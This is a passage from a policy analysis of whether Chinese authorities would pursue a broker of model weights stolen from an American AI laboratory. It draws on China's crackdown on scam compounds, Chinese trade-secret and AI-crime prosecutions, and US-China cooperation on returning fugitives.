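China's first big targets were in Kokang, a part of Myanmar on the Chinese border that the Bai, Wei, Liu and Ming families dominated. The Bais had their own militia, set up 41 compounds for fraud and gambling, and committed crimes involving more than 29 billion yuan ($4.1 billion), according to the BBC's *China sentences infamous Myanmar scam mafia members to death*. The Chinese operation against the families started in July 2023, according to Security Boulevard's *Scam Compound Operators* (2025).

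Myanmar's military refused to stop the scams, from which it was almost certainly profiting. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic rebels attacked the military's allies in Kokang and later captured Laukkaing, the main border town. Beijing tacitly backed the offensive, according to Rainbow Radio Online's *China executes 11 members of Myanmar scam mafia* (2026). In November the head of the Ming family killed himself as Myanmar's authorities, working with Chinese police, moved to arrest him, according to Caixin Global's *China Executes 11 in Myanmar Border Scam Syndicate Crackdown* (2026). The military government changed its mind only after about six months and a military defeat. On 30 January 2024 it handed over Bai Suocheng, the head of the Bai family, and nine other leading figures, according to Shan News' *China Sentences Kokang Leaders to Death Over Cyber Scam Crimes*.

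The sentences were severe. The table uses figures from The Nation's *Death sentences for 11 Ming clan members over Myanmar scam empire* (2025) and The Record's *China sentences 5 Myanmar scam kingpins to death*. A suspended death sentence normally becomes a prison term if the convict commits no further crime.

| Group | People sentenced | Death | Suspended death | Life | Fixed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
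| Ming, September 2025 | 39 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 12 people, 5–24 years |
| Bai, November 2025 | 21 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 9 people, 3–20 years |

China executed the eleven members of the Ming group on 29 January 2026 and four of the Bai group less than a week later. DW reported that Bai Suocheng, the fifth, had died of illness. The Wei and Liu groups were still on trial at the time of the Ming executions.

Deaths as well as fraud help explain these punishments. Regan and Harvey report in *China executes 11 members of gang who ran billion-dollar criminal empire* that the Mings killed workers who tried to escape. The court held that the Bais' activities led to the deaths of six Chinese citizens. Ordinary participants in online fraud typically get sentences of a few months to a few years, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers*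 (2026). A broker who copied files and injured nobody would have much less to fear than the Kokang families did.

Chinese police have also brought home large numbers of low-level suspects. The Ministry of Public Security counted more than 8,000 Chinese nationals returned from Southeast Asian compounds in 2025. Cambodia alone had sent back more than 20,000 suspects by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Key member of telecom fraud syndicate repatriated to China from Cambodia* (2026). By September, the year's total from Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and several other countries was also over 20,000, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026). These counts overlap, so they can't be added.

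Cambodia's own figures cover foreigners of every nationality. Between July 2025 and October 2026 it raided 972 sites, sent home 23,760 people and put 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). Both governments want credit for the campaign, and analysts cited by the Commission called Cambodia's part a "show crackdown" meant to relieve international pressure. But even a crackdown with that motive can deliver thousands of suspects to China, which shows how much help Chinese police can get from a neighbouring country.

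### She Zhijiang and Thailand

China supported She Zhijiang's business before it sought his arrest. She had a criminal conviction and a history of illegal gambling operations when he launched a $15 billion "smart city" at Shwe Kokko in 2017. He promoted it as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Senior Chinese embassy officials took part in the signing ceremony, Xinhua praised the project as a model, and several state-owned companies took contracts to build it. When Shwe Kokko became notorious for fraud, Beijing said the project had never been part of the Belt and Road. China issued an international warrant for She's arrest in 2022.

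Thai police arrested She Zhijiang, and he fought extradition in the Thai courts. Thailand surrendered him in November 2025 after what the Chinese ministry described as a long and complex process, according to CGTN's *Fugitive She Zhijiang extradited to China from Thailand* (2025). A Thai police commander called him China's "top priority" in Newsday. The ministry says he ran gambling sites involving 330,000 people and more than 2.7 billion yuan ($380 million). No verdict appears to be public.

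By then, Thailand had seen that Chinese anger could hurt its tourism industry. In January 2025, criminals abducted a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, in Thailand and took him to a compound in Myanmar. Chinese tourist arrivals then reportedly fell by 33%. In early February, the Thai prime minister met Xi and promised closer police cooperation. Thailand had long resisted having Chinese police on its territory, but later that month it let Chinese security forces take part in cross-border raids. Thai academics and opposition politicians objected that this violated the country's sovereignty.

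Nobody outside the two governments can say how far these events influenced She's extradition, which a Thai court had to approve. But they show how quickly China can get cooperation when the Chinese public is frightened and a neighbouring country needs Chinese tourists.

### Chen Zhi and the bitcoin

The United States and China both wanted Chen Zhi, founder of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and launder money, accusing him of directing forced-labour scam compounds. They also asked a court to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin that the United States already held, according to the Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. It was the department's largest forfeiture action ever.

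China has custody of Chen, though American prosecutors still want him. Cambodia revoked his citizenship in December, arrested him and sent him to China on 6 January 2026 at China's request, according to DVB's *Cambodia extradites alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi to China*. Chinese police accused his group of fraud, illegal business operations, running gambling dens and concealing criminal proceeds, according to MLex's *Prince Group founder Chen's extradition confirmed by Chinese authorities* (2026). They formally arrested him on 6 July. By the end of that month, prosecutors had dropped the charge of concealing proceeds and added copyright infringement and intentional injury, according to the magazine Caixin, quoted in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026). The injury charge can carry the death penalty.

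China had an ordinary reason to prosecute Chen. The ministry says that his associates ran online gambling platforms aimed at Chinese citizens from 2016, and fraud compounds from 2020. But Beijing may also have preferred that he not testify in Brooklyn. According to the Commission's summary of the American indictment, the Prince Group bribed officials of the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security in exchange for protection and advance notice of raids. While Chen is in Chinese custody, Beijing decides who can question him about the alleged bribes. No public evidence shows which reason mattered more.

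China now has the suspect and the United States has the money. Fulcrum's *Cyberfraud in Southeast Asia* describes this sort of result as typical, since both countries have good reasons to fight the fraud but their rivalry hinders cooperation. The two governments could also quarrel over the bitcoin. In October 2026 a court in Tianjin accepted a case to confiscate nearly 62,000 bitcoins, worth about $5.1 billion, connected with Qian Zhimin, whom Britain has imprisoned for money laundering (Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case*). Chinese prosecutors could try to confiscate the Prince Group's bitcoin in the same way.

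Stolen weights would produce a different kind of contest. Only one government can keep a bitcoin, but both could end up with the model.

### Losses in the two countries

The Commission argues that China's crackdown was selective, and that by going after compounds that defrauded Chinese people, Beijing showed the gangs they could earn more at less risk by defrauding Americans. It mainly cites figures for 2024, when China reported a 30% fall in money lost to online scams, while American losses rose by about 40%. The Commission put American losses to the compounds at $5 billion or more that year, and the US Treasury later estimated $10 billion. The estimates are too far apart for either to be very precise, but a large rise in American losses is hard to doubt.

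The gangs also changed whom they hired. After Chinese-led crackdowns, gangs in Shwe Kokko began recruiting English speakers, and compounds in Laos used false job advertisements to lure Indians who could write to Americans and Europeans.

This is good evidence that the gangs moved towards foreign victims, but weaker evidence that China meant them to. Chinese losses fell partly because the government monitored social media more closely and tightened controls on banks, as the Commission acknowledges. Any country that protects its own citizens well makes people elsewhere more attractive targets. The figures would also look much the same if Chinese police had been willing to help American victims but had not been asked.

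China's own statements support the charge of selectivity better than the loss figures do. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on fraud committed abroad against residents of China, and its wording appeared to exclude foreign victims. In December 2025 the Ministry of Public Security offered 200,000 yuan ($28,400) for information on each of 100 people it wanted for scams "targeting Chinese citizens". The Commission also points to Wan Kuok-koi, a Macau-born gangster known as Broken Tooth. He set up a cluster of compounds in Myanmar, and his association spreads Beijing's views on Taiwan and Hong Kong. As of July 2025, China had taken no action against his businesses.

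The court closed the gap in July 2024 by stating that online fraud against people outside China is also a crime, but enforcement has been limited. In 2024 China prosecuted about 78,000 people for online fraud, 54% more than the year before, yet the Commission found only about 40 cases in recent years against groups inside China that targeted foreigners. Many of these groups are made up of people who learned to run scams in Southeast Asia, were brought back under arrest and now work from ordinary flats. Some see this kind of fraud as patriotic. When police in Jiangxi Province arrested four men who had swindled only Japanese victims, some people online called them "anti-Japanese heroes".

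According to the Commission, the number is low because foreign victims almost never report the crime to Chinese police, so prosecutors have little evidence. This explanation is more encouraging than the Commission's general argument. If lack of evidence is the main obstacle, the FBI could remove it in a case of stolen weights by sending a complaint and the laboratory's server logs. But better evidence won't help if Chinese police don't care about foreign victims.

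American officials disagree about how far Beijing is to blame. Reva Price, a Commission member, told Congress in March 2026 that Beijing had quietly supported several compound leaders, The Record reported. Two months later, *Crime, Corruption, and Power* (2026), a bipartisan report from the House Select Committee on China, found neither direct state control nor a state-backed conspiracy. Selective enforcement doesn't require a conspiracy, because police with limited time will usually put their own citizens first. The FBI's own statements on scam centres are mostly about Americans.

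Beijing doesn't appear to have answered the Commission directly, but it makes its case in a three-part documentary that the Ministry of Public Security produced with state television. Deng (2026) describes the series in the Global Times article *Major three-part documentary chronicles China's efforts on combating Myanmar telecom fraud*. It starts with gangs that preyed on Chinese citizens and ends with China leading an international effort. Some evidence supports this account. In September 2026 China founded an anti-fraud alliance with 46 member countries. The ministry also pays for Operation First Light, an Interpol campaign that led to more than 5,800 arrests in 2026, according to Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*. Palau, which recognises Taiwan, was one of the countries that deported suspects. Chinese money therefore helps protect foreigners,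 though critics would add that it also gives China influence over other countries' police.

### The Dubai operation

In April 2026, police in Dubai raided nine scam centres in an operation with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security. They arrested 275 people, and Thai police arrested one more. Xinhua called it the first joint operation by the police of China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The centres targeted Americans, who lost millions of dollars, so the operation is the best evidence that China will help when the victims are American.

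The FBI did much of the detective work. Its San Diego office opened an investigation in 2025, and agents traced the schemes to Dubai using victims' complaints, financial and cryptocurrency records, and information from Meta (The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai*). The Dubai police ran a parallel investigation and led the raids under the name Tri-Force Sentinel (Ali, *Dubai Police-led global sting nets 276 in fraud crackdown*). American prosecutors charged six people, two of whom remained at large.

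The Chinese police's contribution is not public. In the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026), American officials thank Thai police for catching a key suspect and Meta for "critical information", but give no details of the Chinese role beyond "unprecedented cooperation". Chinese officers may have identified suspects or shared files on the gangs, or they may have had little more than a nominal role.

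China also gave up very little by helping in Dubai. Another country's police made the arrests on their own territory, and the four arrestees whom the United States charged were Burmese and Indonesian. Nothing published connects the centres with Chinese officials or with technology that China wants. To catch the broker, Chinese police would have to act inside China, perhaps against a Chinese citizen, and over a product that Chinese companies would like to own.

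### Which conditions the broker's case would meet

Four conditions made China more likely to act against the compounds. A theft from an American laboratory would meet few of them at first.

| Condition | Evidence from the campaign | Theft from an American laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese victims | Present in Kokang and in the cases of She and Chen; Dubai is the main exception | Not met, unless somebody uses the model against Chinese people |
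| Public anger in China | Tourists avoided Thailand after Wang Xing's abduction, and joint raids followed within weeks | Unlikely; some people might admire the thieves |
| Leverage over the host state | A rebel offensive in Myanmar; tourism in Thailand | Not needed while the broker is in China; useful if a buyer is in a country such as Cambodia |
| No embarrassment to officials | Beijing disowned She's project in Myanmar before it pursued him | Met only if no Chinese agency or important company bought a copy |

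Chen's case complicates the last condition. American prosecutors had already accused Chinese officials of taking his group's bribes, and China still went to some trouble to get him. Beijing may particularly want custody of suspects who could embarrass it. Chinese police might therefore arrest the broker quickly because a state laboratory was among the customers, and then tell the FBI nothing about the sales. That would stop the broker from selling more copies, but the Americans would have no way to find those already sold.

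Chinese police's handling of seized equipment supports the same conclusion. In 2023 they took part in raids in Laos that yielded at least 640 computers and phones, and in August 2024 the ministry announced that its officers had brought a "large quantity" of devices back from Myanmar. These devices probably hold personal data about American victims. Jason Tower, a specialist on organised crime in the region, testified to the Commission that China had been unwilling to share what it learned from them with other countries. If police treated the broker's computer the same way, China would have the weights and the list of buyers.

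Corruption is a danger too. If the Prince Group could pay for advance notice of raids, a well-connected broker could do the same, and might then publish the model before the seven days were up. The FBI could lower the risk by going to a few senior officers in Beijing instead of the local police, but that would take longer.

Even a willing Chinese force may not be quick enough. In one case the ministry announced in September 2026, police in Jilin Province identified a ring in January that had defrauded elderly people of possibly billions of yuan, but they didn't begin making arrests until July. A single broker who advertises in public should be easier to catch than a gang of 257 suspects in four countries, but there is no public example from the campaign of an investigation that took only a week.

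The missing condition, Chinese victims, could be met if a scam compound bought the stolen model. The compounds already depend on AI. People who had worked in compounds in Myanmar told Reuters that scammers used ChatGPT more than any other AI tool, and one seller claimed to have installed face-swapping software at more than 1,000 sites. OpenAI has cut off some of these users, so a gang might well want its own copy of a model. If American investigators found that the broker had sold to a compound that defrauds Chinese people, they could ask for help on the same grounds as in any other fraud case. Chinese officers might reply that the gang could have downloaded a free model that was nearly as good. By the time investigators could report such a buyer, at least one copy would already be outside China.

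## How China polices AI crime and trade-secret theft at home

Chinese police could arrest the broker in China without another government's permission. They solve some online crimes within days, and Chinese courts have imprisoned people for deleting AI models and for stealing technology from companies in China. There is much less evidence that the police and courts would act the same way if the victim were an American laboratory.

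### Crimes committed with AI

A fraud case in Kunshan, a city near Shanghai, suggests that Chinese police could make arrests within a week. Police there located a suspected hideout abroad in eight hours and issued an arrest warrant 24 hours later, according to China Daily (2025). They arrested nine suspects and recovered more than 70% of the victim's money within three days. The newspaper largely credits a team of 35 officers, set up in May 2024, who support investigators with AI and large databases. The team had helped solve 609 fraud cases and recover 32.47 million yuan ($4.6 million).

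A state newspaper will naturally choose an impressive case, and fraud is often easier to trace than a copied file because the victim's bank has a record of where the money first went. But the broker has to advertise, log in and move a terabyte of data through Chinese networks, whose operators must give their records to the police. If local officers took months to find the broker, it would most likely be because they had other priorities.

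Chinese police also have experience with false identities. Police in Qingdao broke up a ring that had made more than 50,000 deepfake videos of faces, which fraudsters used to fool facial recognition systems and register accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). A broker might well advertise from such an account, which would be in someone else's name, so police would have to trace the person who bought it.

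In July 2026 the Ministry of Public Security described new detection tools, closer oversight and planned legislation against AI-enabled crime, according to MLex's *China strengthens AI crime crackdown, deepens global telecom fraud fight* (2026). Its cybersecurity bureau also pursues people who spread rumours online. Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026) describes one of the bureau's published cases, in which a person surnamed Huang used AI to pose as police officers in promotional videos. Gao and colleagues (2025), Beijing police officers writing in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, find gaps in both the law and the technical defences against AI crime, and want more international cooperation.

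Official totals don't count crimes committed with AI separately, but they do show that police handle far more fraud cases than intellectual property cases. The authorities solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025, according to *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* (Yang, 2026). In the first half of 2026, police investigated 18,900 cases of intellectual property infringement and counterfeiting and arrested 33,800 suspects, according to the investor news service Zhitongcaijing (2026). The intellectual property figures include fake goods, so technology theft accounts for only part of them.

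### The engineer who deleted 89 terabytes

Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of AI models shows that a Chinese court can treat a crime against an AI company seriously. An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang joined a technology company in January 2024 to work on AI-generated short dramas. Wang also took private jobs and wanted to use the company's computers for them. That September, Wang ran a deletion command on the company's servers that lasted 17 hours and erased 89 terabytes of models and training data (长江云新闻, *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据*, 2026).

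Wang claimed to have deleted the files by mistake. Prosecutors found messages on Wang's phone about the private work and used them to show that the deletion was deliberate, according to 北京新闻 (2026), a Beijing news service. They put the company's loss at about 204,000 yuan ($29,000), counting the staff time and computing power needed to repair the data. The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and a higher court rejected the appeal in June 2026. National Business Daily (2026) wrote that the courts had defined for the first time how criminal law protects an AI company's core assets.

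The sentence is nearly six times as long as the one Linwei Ding received in San Francisco for stealing Google's secrets. But the method used to calculate the loss would not work for a theft, because a theft leaves nothing to repair.

### Prosecutions for stolen technology

Prosecutors in Shandong Province faced a similar difficulty with a stolen herbicide process. A chemical company had spent more than 400 million yuan ($57 million) on the project over eight years. Three employees left in 2022 with copies of its files and joined another firm, which had not yet made any product from them. There were no sales to count, so the prosecutors had experts estimate what a licence would reasonably have cost, according to the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报 (2026). The experts' estimate of more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) was used by the prosecutors as a basis for conviction and sentencing.

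This is probably the best Chinese example to follow when valuing weights that a broker holds but has not sold. The licence fee was about 2% of what the company had spent. At the same ratio, a model that cost $200 million to train would have a licence fee of $4 million, far above China's criminal threshold for trade-secret theft. The ratio is only a rough guide, because licences for frontier models have no market price.

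Valuers used another method in a case in Jiangsu Province, where three former employees of a carbon nanotube maker took its catalyst formulas to a competitor and disclosed them in a patent application. The valuers put the formulas at 37.4 million yuan ($5.3 million), based on the income they could be expected to earn. Prosecutors learned of the theft in June 2023 while visiting the company, helped it prepare its complaint and advised the police on what evidence to collect. The court passed sentence in October 2025, 28 months later, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s SPP Releases 2025 Typical Cases of Criminal Intellectual Property Protection* (2026).

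The prosecutors' attention may matter as much as the valuation. An American laboratory with no office in China would not receive such a visit, and its staff would have to explain their evidence from abroad. Police could therefore treat it worse than a local company without intending to discriminate.

A Shanghai court convicted Guo, a co-founder of an AI chip company, of stealing trade secrets. CIPToday's *China rules on its first trade secret case in the AI sector* (2024) calls this China's first trade secret theft case in the AI industry. The investigation began when the company found an unauthorised computer in its server room. AFD China's *Huawei Chip Theft Case Verdict Now Final* (2025) reports that the convictions of 14 people for stealing chip technology from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, became final in 2025.

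Market regulators, rather than criminal courts, handle some trade-secret thefts. Sun, a senior algorithm expert at an AI company in Hangzhou, registered a rival firm in a spouse's name and sent it prompts, review rules and data-labelling instructions. The city's market regulator ordered Sun to stop and imposed a fine of 350,000 yuan ($50,000), according to China IP Law Update's *China’s SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected*. Shanghai's regulator handled 58 trade-secret cases in three years and collected nearly 5 million yuan in fines (GMT8 Press' *In the past three years, the supervisory department in Shanghai has handled* (2026)). That averages about $12,000 a case. If officials left the theft of model weights to the regulator, a broker could cover a fine as large as Sun's by selling two copies at the price TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code.

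| Offender | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Beijing | Deleted an employer's models and training data | Five years and ten months in prison |
| Three former employees, Jiangsu | Took catalyst formulas worth 37.4 million yuan | Between three and a half and three and three-quarter years in prison, with fines |
| Guo, Shanghai | Stole trade secrets in the AI chip industry | Two years, suspended; fine of 100,000 yuan |
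| Tian, Shanghai | Told a foreign consultancy how a chip company buys silicon wafers | Prison and a fine |
| Sun, Hangzhou | Gave prompts and labelling rules to a rival firm | Fine of 350,000 yuan from a regulator |

Tian's case moved fastest. Tian, a purchasing manager, took part in a paid video call in March 2024 and earned just over 3,600 yuan (about $500). The Shanghai State Security Bureau opened an investigation less than three months later, and a court sentenced Tian in February 2025 after a closed trial. The case was simpler than the one in Jiangsu, and Tian pleaded guilty. State security officers do not usually spend months on a crime involving so little money, but they did here because the information had gone abroad, and the prosecutors described the case as a matter of national security. If a thief brought an American model to China, the information would be entering the country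 instead.

### Model weights in court

No Chinese court is publicly known to have convicted anyone of stealing model weights, or to have ruled that weights are a trade secret. The closest decision is in a civil case brought by Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Douyin had trained a model that turns live video of its users into cartoons, and it sued a competitor for using the same model. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found for Douyin, but under a general clause against unfair competition. The Supreme People's Court has since included a dispute over model weights, apparently this one, among the cases it publishes to guide other courts, according to China IP Law Update.

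Liao Huijiao, a doctoral researcher at Tongji University, examines the ruling in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数* (2026). Douyin had put the model on every user's phone, so it would have struggled to show that the model was secret. The competitor may also have extracted it from the app, which would probably count as lawful reverse engineering. Weights that a laboratory keeps on guarded servers would raise neither problem. The case therefore leaves open whether such weights are a trade secret, and there is a reasonable argument that they are.

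It is also unclear how much the court decided about weights. Liao Huijiao points out that some of the "parameters" the court listed were settings rather than weights, chosen by engineers before training, such as the size of the filters that scan an image. Some technical commentators suspected that the competitor had distilled the model from its outputs without ever copying the file.

The clause that helped Douyin would be of little use against the broker because it supports a lawsuit but not an arrest, and the claimant normally has to show that the two sides compete. A broker who sells one stolen file does not obviously compete with an AI laboratory, and a hacker who publishes it to show off competes even less. Liao Huijiao proposes a new ten-year right over weights that would cover people who take, use or resell them without permission, but not distillation, with exceptions for research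 and safety testing. China has not adopted such a right, so for now police would have to rely on the laws against hacking and handling stolen data, or test the trade secret argument.

Chinese courts have gone further with the materials used to make a model. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, describes three civil cases in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*:

- A Shenzhen court protected a recommendation algorithm built from publicly known models. The secret lay in which models the company had chosen after testing thousands of possibilities, and how it ranked them.
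- The Supreme People's Court protected training code and nearly a million labelled images that taught a device to recognise where a user's finger is pointing.
- A Beijing appeal court refused trade secret protection to a collection of recorded speech because its owner had already told the public where to download it. The owner still won on grounds of unfair competition.

The finger-recognition case is the most useful for tracing a buyer. The company's former chief technology officer founded a new firm, and three of the company's developers joined it. The company had taken 17 months to develop its technology, but the new firm supplied equivalent technology less than two months after its founding. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) reports that the court compared what the two products did because the company could not inspect the new firm's code. The court then required the new firm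 to prove that it had developed the technology itself, and the firm could not do so.

An American laboratory could make the same argument against a Chinese company that suddenly offered a model as good as its own. The company would have to produce training records and show that it had enough chips. But distillation can also make models behave similarly, and the Associated Press reported in September that American agencies already accuse Chinese firms of it. A company that had bought stolen weights might prefer to admit to distilling the model, which is much less likely to be a crime. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would also have to prove the theft, and the company would not have to prove its innocence.

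### Cases with foreign victims

Chinese courts punish crimes against foreign companies. The criminal cases released as examples for 2024 involved several foreign owners of intellectual property, including Lego and Universal Studios, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court and the Supreme People’s Procuratorate Release Typical Cases* (2025). In the Lego case, an education company in Shanghai counterfeited a registered trademark. Such prosecutions also protect Chinese parents from fakes and do not deprive China of technology it wants, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a Chinese AI company bought a stolen American model.

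Ding's case is closer, but it doesn't show how the Chinese police would respond to a complaint. Nothing public suggests that Google complained to them or that they opened their own case against Ding's Chinese company, Zhisuan. Beijing protested the American sanctions on Zhisuan, but by then American prosecutors had accused Ding of helping the Chinese state, which gave Beijing a reason to defend the company whatever it thought of the theft.

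Comparing how often foreign and Chinese victims win would not show whether police and courts treat them equally, even with complete figures. Foreign companies may sue only when their evidence is overwhelming, which would make their success rate look high. Police may also turn down weak or awkward complaints before they reach a court. To detect bias at that stage, a researcher would need to know how many complaints each group made and how many the police investigated.

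Published judgments give a poor picture of either stage. Officials choose the model cases as lessons for other courts and prosecutors, so they probably pick successes and leave out failures. Courts often hear trade secret cases in private, as they did Tian's, and published accounts usually hide the companies' names. *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People’s Court IP Tribunal (2025)* (Zhao, 2026) covers the country's most important court for these disputes but can draw only on the judgments that court made public.

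Chinese claimants have difficulties too. In 2021 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court said that trade-secret owners struggled to prove their cases, partly because they kept poor evidence. Courts have since made this easier. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) finds that owners can now win a civil suit whatever happens in the criminal case, and that they need less evidence before the accused has to answer. In one published case, a court awarded 166 million yuan ($24 million). A foreign laboratory can in principle use the same rules.

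### Chinese laboratories as future victims

China has growing reasons of its own to punish model theft. In July 2026 it was considering a national security law against AI theft, and officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to advanced models (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*). Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so nobody needs to steal them. If more of the best ones stay on company servers, their owners will need police who know how to investigate stolen weights and courts that accept weights as a trade secret. The same police expertise and legal protection would then be available in an American company's case.

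The commerce ministry also presents China as a victim. That same month it said that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The statement was about distillation and was useful to Beijing in an argument with Washington, but a government that complains about such copying will find it a little harder to dismiss the theft of an entire American model.

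The same developments could equally produce a system that protects only Chinese companies. A national security law would mainly target secrets leaving China, and officers enforcing it would look for people like Tian. Every victim of technology theft described above was a company operating in China. Local officials also benefit when local AI firms succeed, and might hesitate to raid one that had bought a stolen American model.

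On present evidence, Chinese authorities seem more likely than not to protect a Chinese company that bought the weights, but it is less clear whether they would protect the broker. A private criminal who sells hacking tools or stolen models to anyone who pays in cryptocurrency endangers Chinese firms and has few allies in government. Police might therefore arrest the broker and leave the best-connected customer alone.

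A prosecution for stealing a Chinese laboratory's weights would show that the police had the skill and that the law was adequate, but not that they would act for a foreigner. The clearest test would be the case of a broker who had sold two unreleased models, one Chinese and one American. If prosecutors charged both thefts, valued them by the same method and pursued a Chinese company that had bought the American model, it would be hard to argue that they enforced the law selectively. The fear of selective enforcement would be justified if the indictment mentioned only the Chinese model even though the American laboratory had sent a full complaint. Outsiders would need to see the indictment to tell, and a closed trial could prevent them from seeing it.

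## What China asks in return: the repatriation of fugitives

If Chinese police pursued a thief on behalf of an American laboratory, their government would probably want something in return. For more than a decade it has asked the United States to send back officials, businesspeople and others who went abroad and face criminal charges at home. American officials can lawfully return some of them, but only slowly, and a few are known mainly as opponents of the Communist Party.

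### Fox Hunt and Sky Net

The Ministry of Public Security began Operation Fox Hunt in 2014 to bring home people suspected of economic crimes. Sky Net, a broader campaign against corruption, followed in March 2015. A Communist Party office for fugitives and stolen assets directs Sky Net, anti-corruption investigators recover money, and the police and the central bank target the underground banks that move it abroad, according to Cao (2025), in *'Sky Net' drive snares more than 14,000*.

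The method depends on where the suspect is. Countries that have an extradition treaty with China can extradite the suspect, and China asks other countries to deport them. Chinese officials also try to persuade suspects to return voluntarily, and the courts give them an incentive to do so. China's Supreme People's Court (2026) contrasts Yao Jinqi, who got a reduced sentence of six years for bribery after a European country extradited him, with Huang Haiyong, who resisted extradition from Peru for eight years and got 15 years for smuggling. The comparison isn't exact because the crimes were different, but fugitives could still conclude that resisting return risks a longer sentence.

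If the suspect does not return, Chinese courts can confiscate the proceeds of the crime or try the suspect in absentia. Li Huabo, a county finance official, embezzled 94 million yuan (about $13 million) and fled to Singapore. After a Chinese court ordered the confiscation of his assets in 2015, Singapore returned the money he had moved there and sent him back to China, where he is serving a life sentence.

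Sky Net brought back more than 14,000 people from over 120 countries and regions in its first decade. Only 2,999 of them, about a fifth, were party members or government officials. Xinhua's *Red Notice fugitive extradited back to China* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 963. Yang's *Campaign to bring back graft fugitives bears fruit* (2026) counts 782 people in the first 11 months of that year, of whom 61, or 8%, were party members or officials. These are China's own totals, and they don't show how many people returned freely.

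Nobody appears to publish a current count of targets in the United States. When China released a list of its 100 most wanted corruption suspects in April 2015, it thought 40 of them were in the United States. By late 2025, 64 of the 100 had returned, and none of the remaining 36 were in Asia. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in 2020 that hundreds of Fox Hunt's targets lived in the United States and that many were citizens or permanent residents.

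### Fugitives in the police talks

The two countries addressed the repatriation of fugitives in the LECD in October 2017. Each promised not to become a "safe haven" for the other's fugitives, and they planned regular meetings to choose "viable" cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. They also agreed to respect each other's sovereignty and laws when pursuing fugitives. The Americans had good reason to want that limit, because Chinese agents were already pressuring people in the United States to return to China.

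A separate clause dealt with people whom American authorities had ordered to leave. This was mainly an American demand, since the United States can't deport people to China unless China accepts them. The two governments mostly want different people returned. Washington wants China to take ordinary immigrants who have lost their cases, while Beijing wants particular suspects, who often have lawyers, money and a claim to stay. Deporting a suspect who already has a final removal order suits both governments.

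China suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants in August 2022, but fugitives are now a regular part of the police talks. In July 2026 Patel praised an "already successful fugitive task force" (Li, 2026, *FBI director meets China’s public security chief in Beijing on crime crackdown*).

### What American law allows

American police can't arrest someone just because Interpol has issued a Red Notice, a request to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person. They need a legal ground under American law, and extradition almost never provides one without a treaty. The main exception covers some foreigners accused of violent crimes against Americans abroad, so it would not apply to a Chinese corruption suspect.

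Immigration law is the usual substitute for extradition. If the suspect is a foreigner who overstayed a visa, lied to get one or committed certain crimes, the government can detain them and ask an immigration judge for a removal order. The suspect can appeal to a board within the Justice Department and then usually to a federal court. American citizens can't be removed, so the government would first have to persuade a court to cancel the suspect's citizenship, for example because the suspect got it by fraud.

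The suspect may claim asylum, which requires a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as political opinion. American law denies asylum when there are serious reasons to believe the applicant committed a serious non-political crime abroad. Good evidence from Chinese police could therefore defeat an asylum claim, but an accusation alone probably would not.

Protection against torture is harder to overcome. The United States may not send anyone to a country where it is more likely than not that officials would torture them or knowingly let others do it. There is no exception for criminals, however strong the evidence against them. China can promise not to mistreat a particular person, and American officials can accept the promise if they find it reliable, but they would have to explain why. The United States may still send a person who wins on this ground to another country.

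The United States can also prosecute a fugitive in its own courts. Although stealing public money in China is not a crime under American law, laundering that money through American banks is. Xu Guojun, a former Bank of China manager, served a prison sentence in the United States for his part in a large embezzlement before he was sent back to China, where a court sentenced him to life in prison. Both countries were able to punish him, but he did not return to China until 20 years after he fled.

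Some suspects give up before their cases end. Yang Xiuzhu, a former deputy mayor of Wenzhou and first on the list of 100, sought asylum while in American immigration detention, but withdrew her claim and flew home in 2016. China counts her return as a surrender. She would probably not have returned so soon if the Americans had released her.

### Guo Wengui

China's favourite example of a fugitive the Americans should have returned is Guo Wengui, a property tycoon who fled about a decade ago. Chinese authorities accused him of rape, kidnapping, bribery and other crimes, and obtained a Red Notice. Guo denied the charges and said that officials were persecuting him for exposing their corruption. He settled in New York, joined Trump's Mar-a-Lago club and, with the political strategist Steve Bannon, announced a plan to overthrow the Chinese government.

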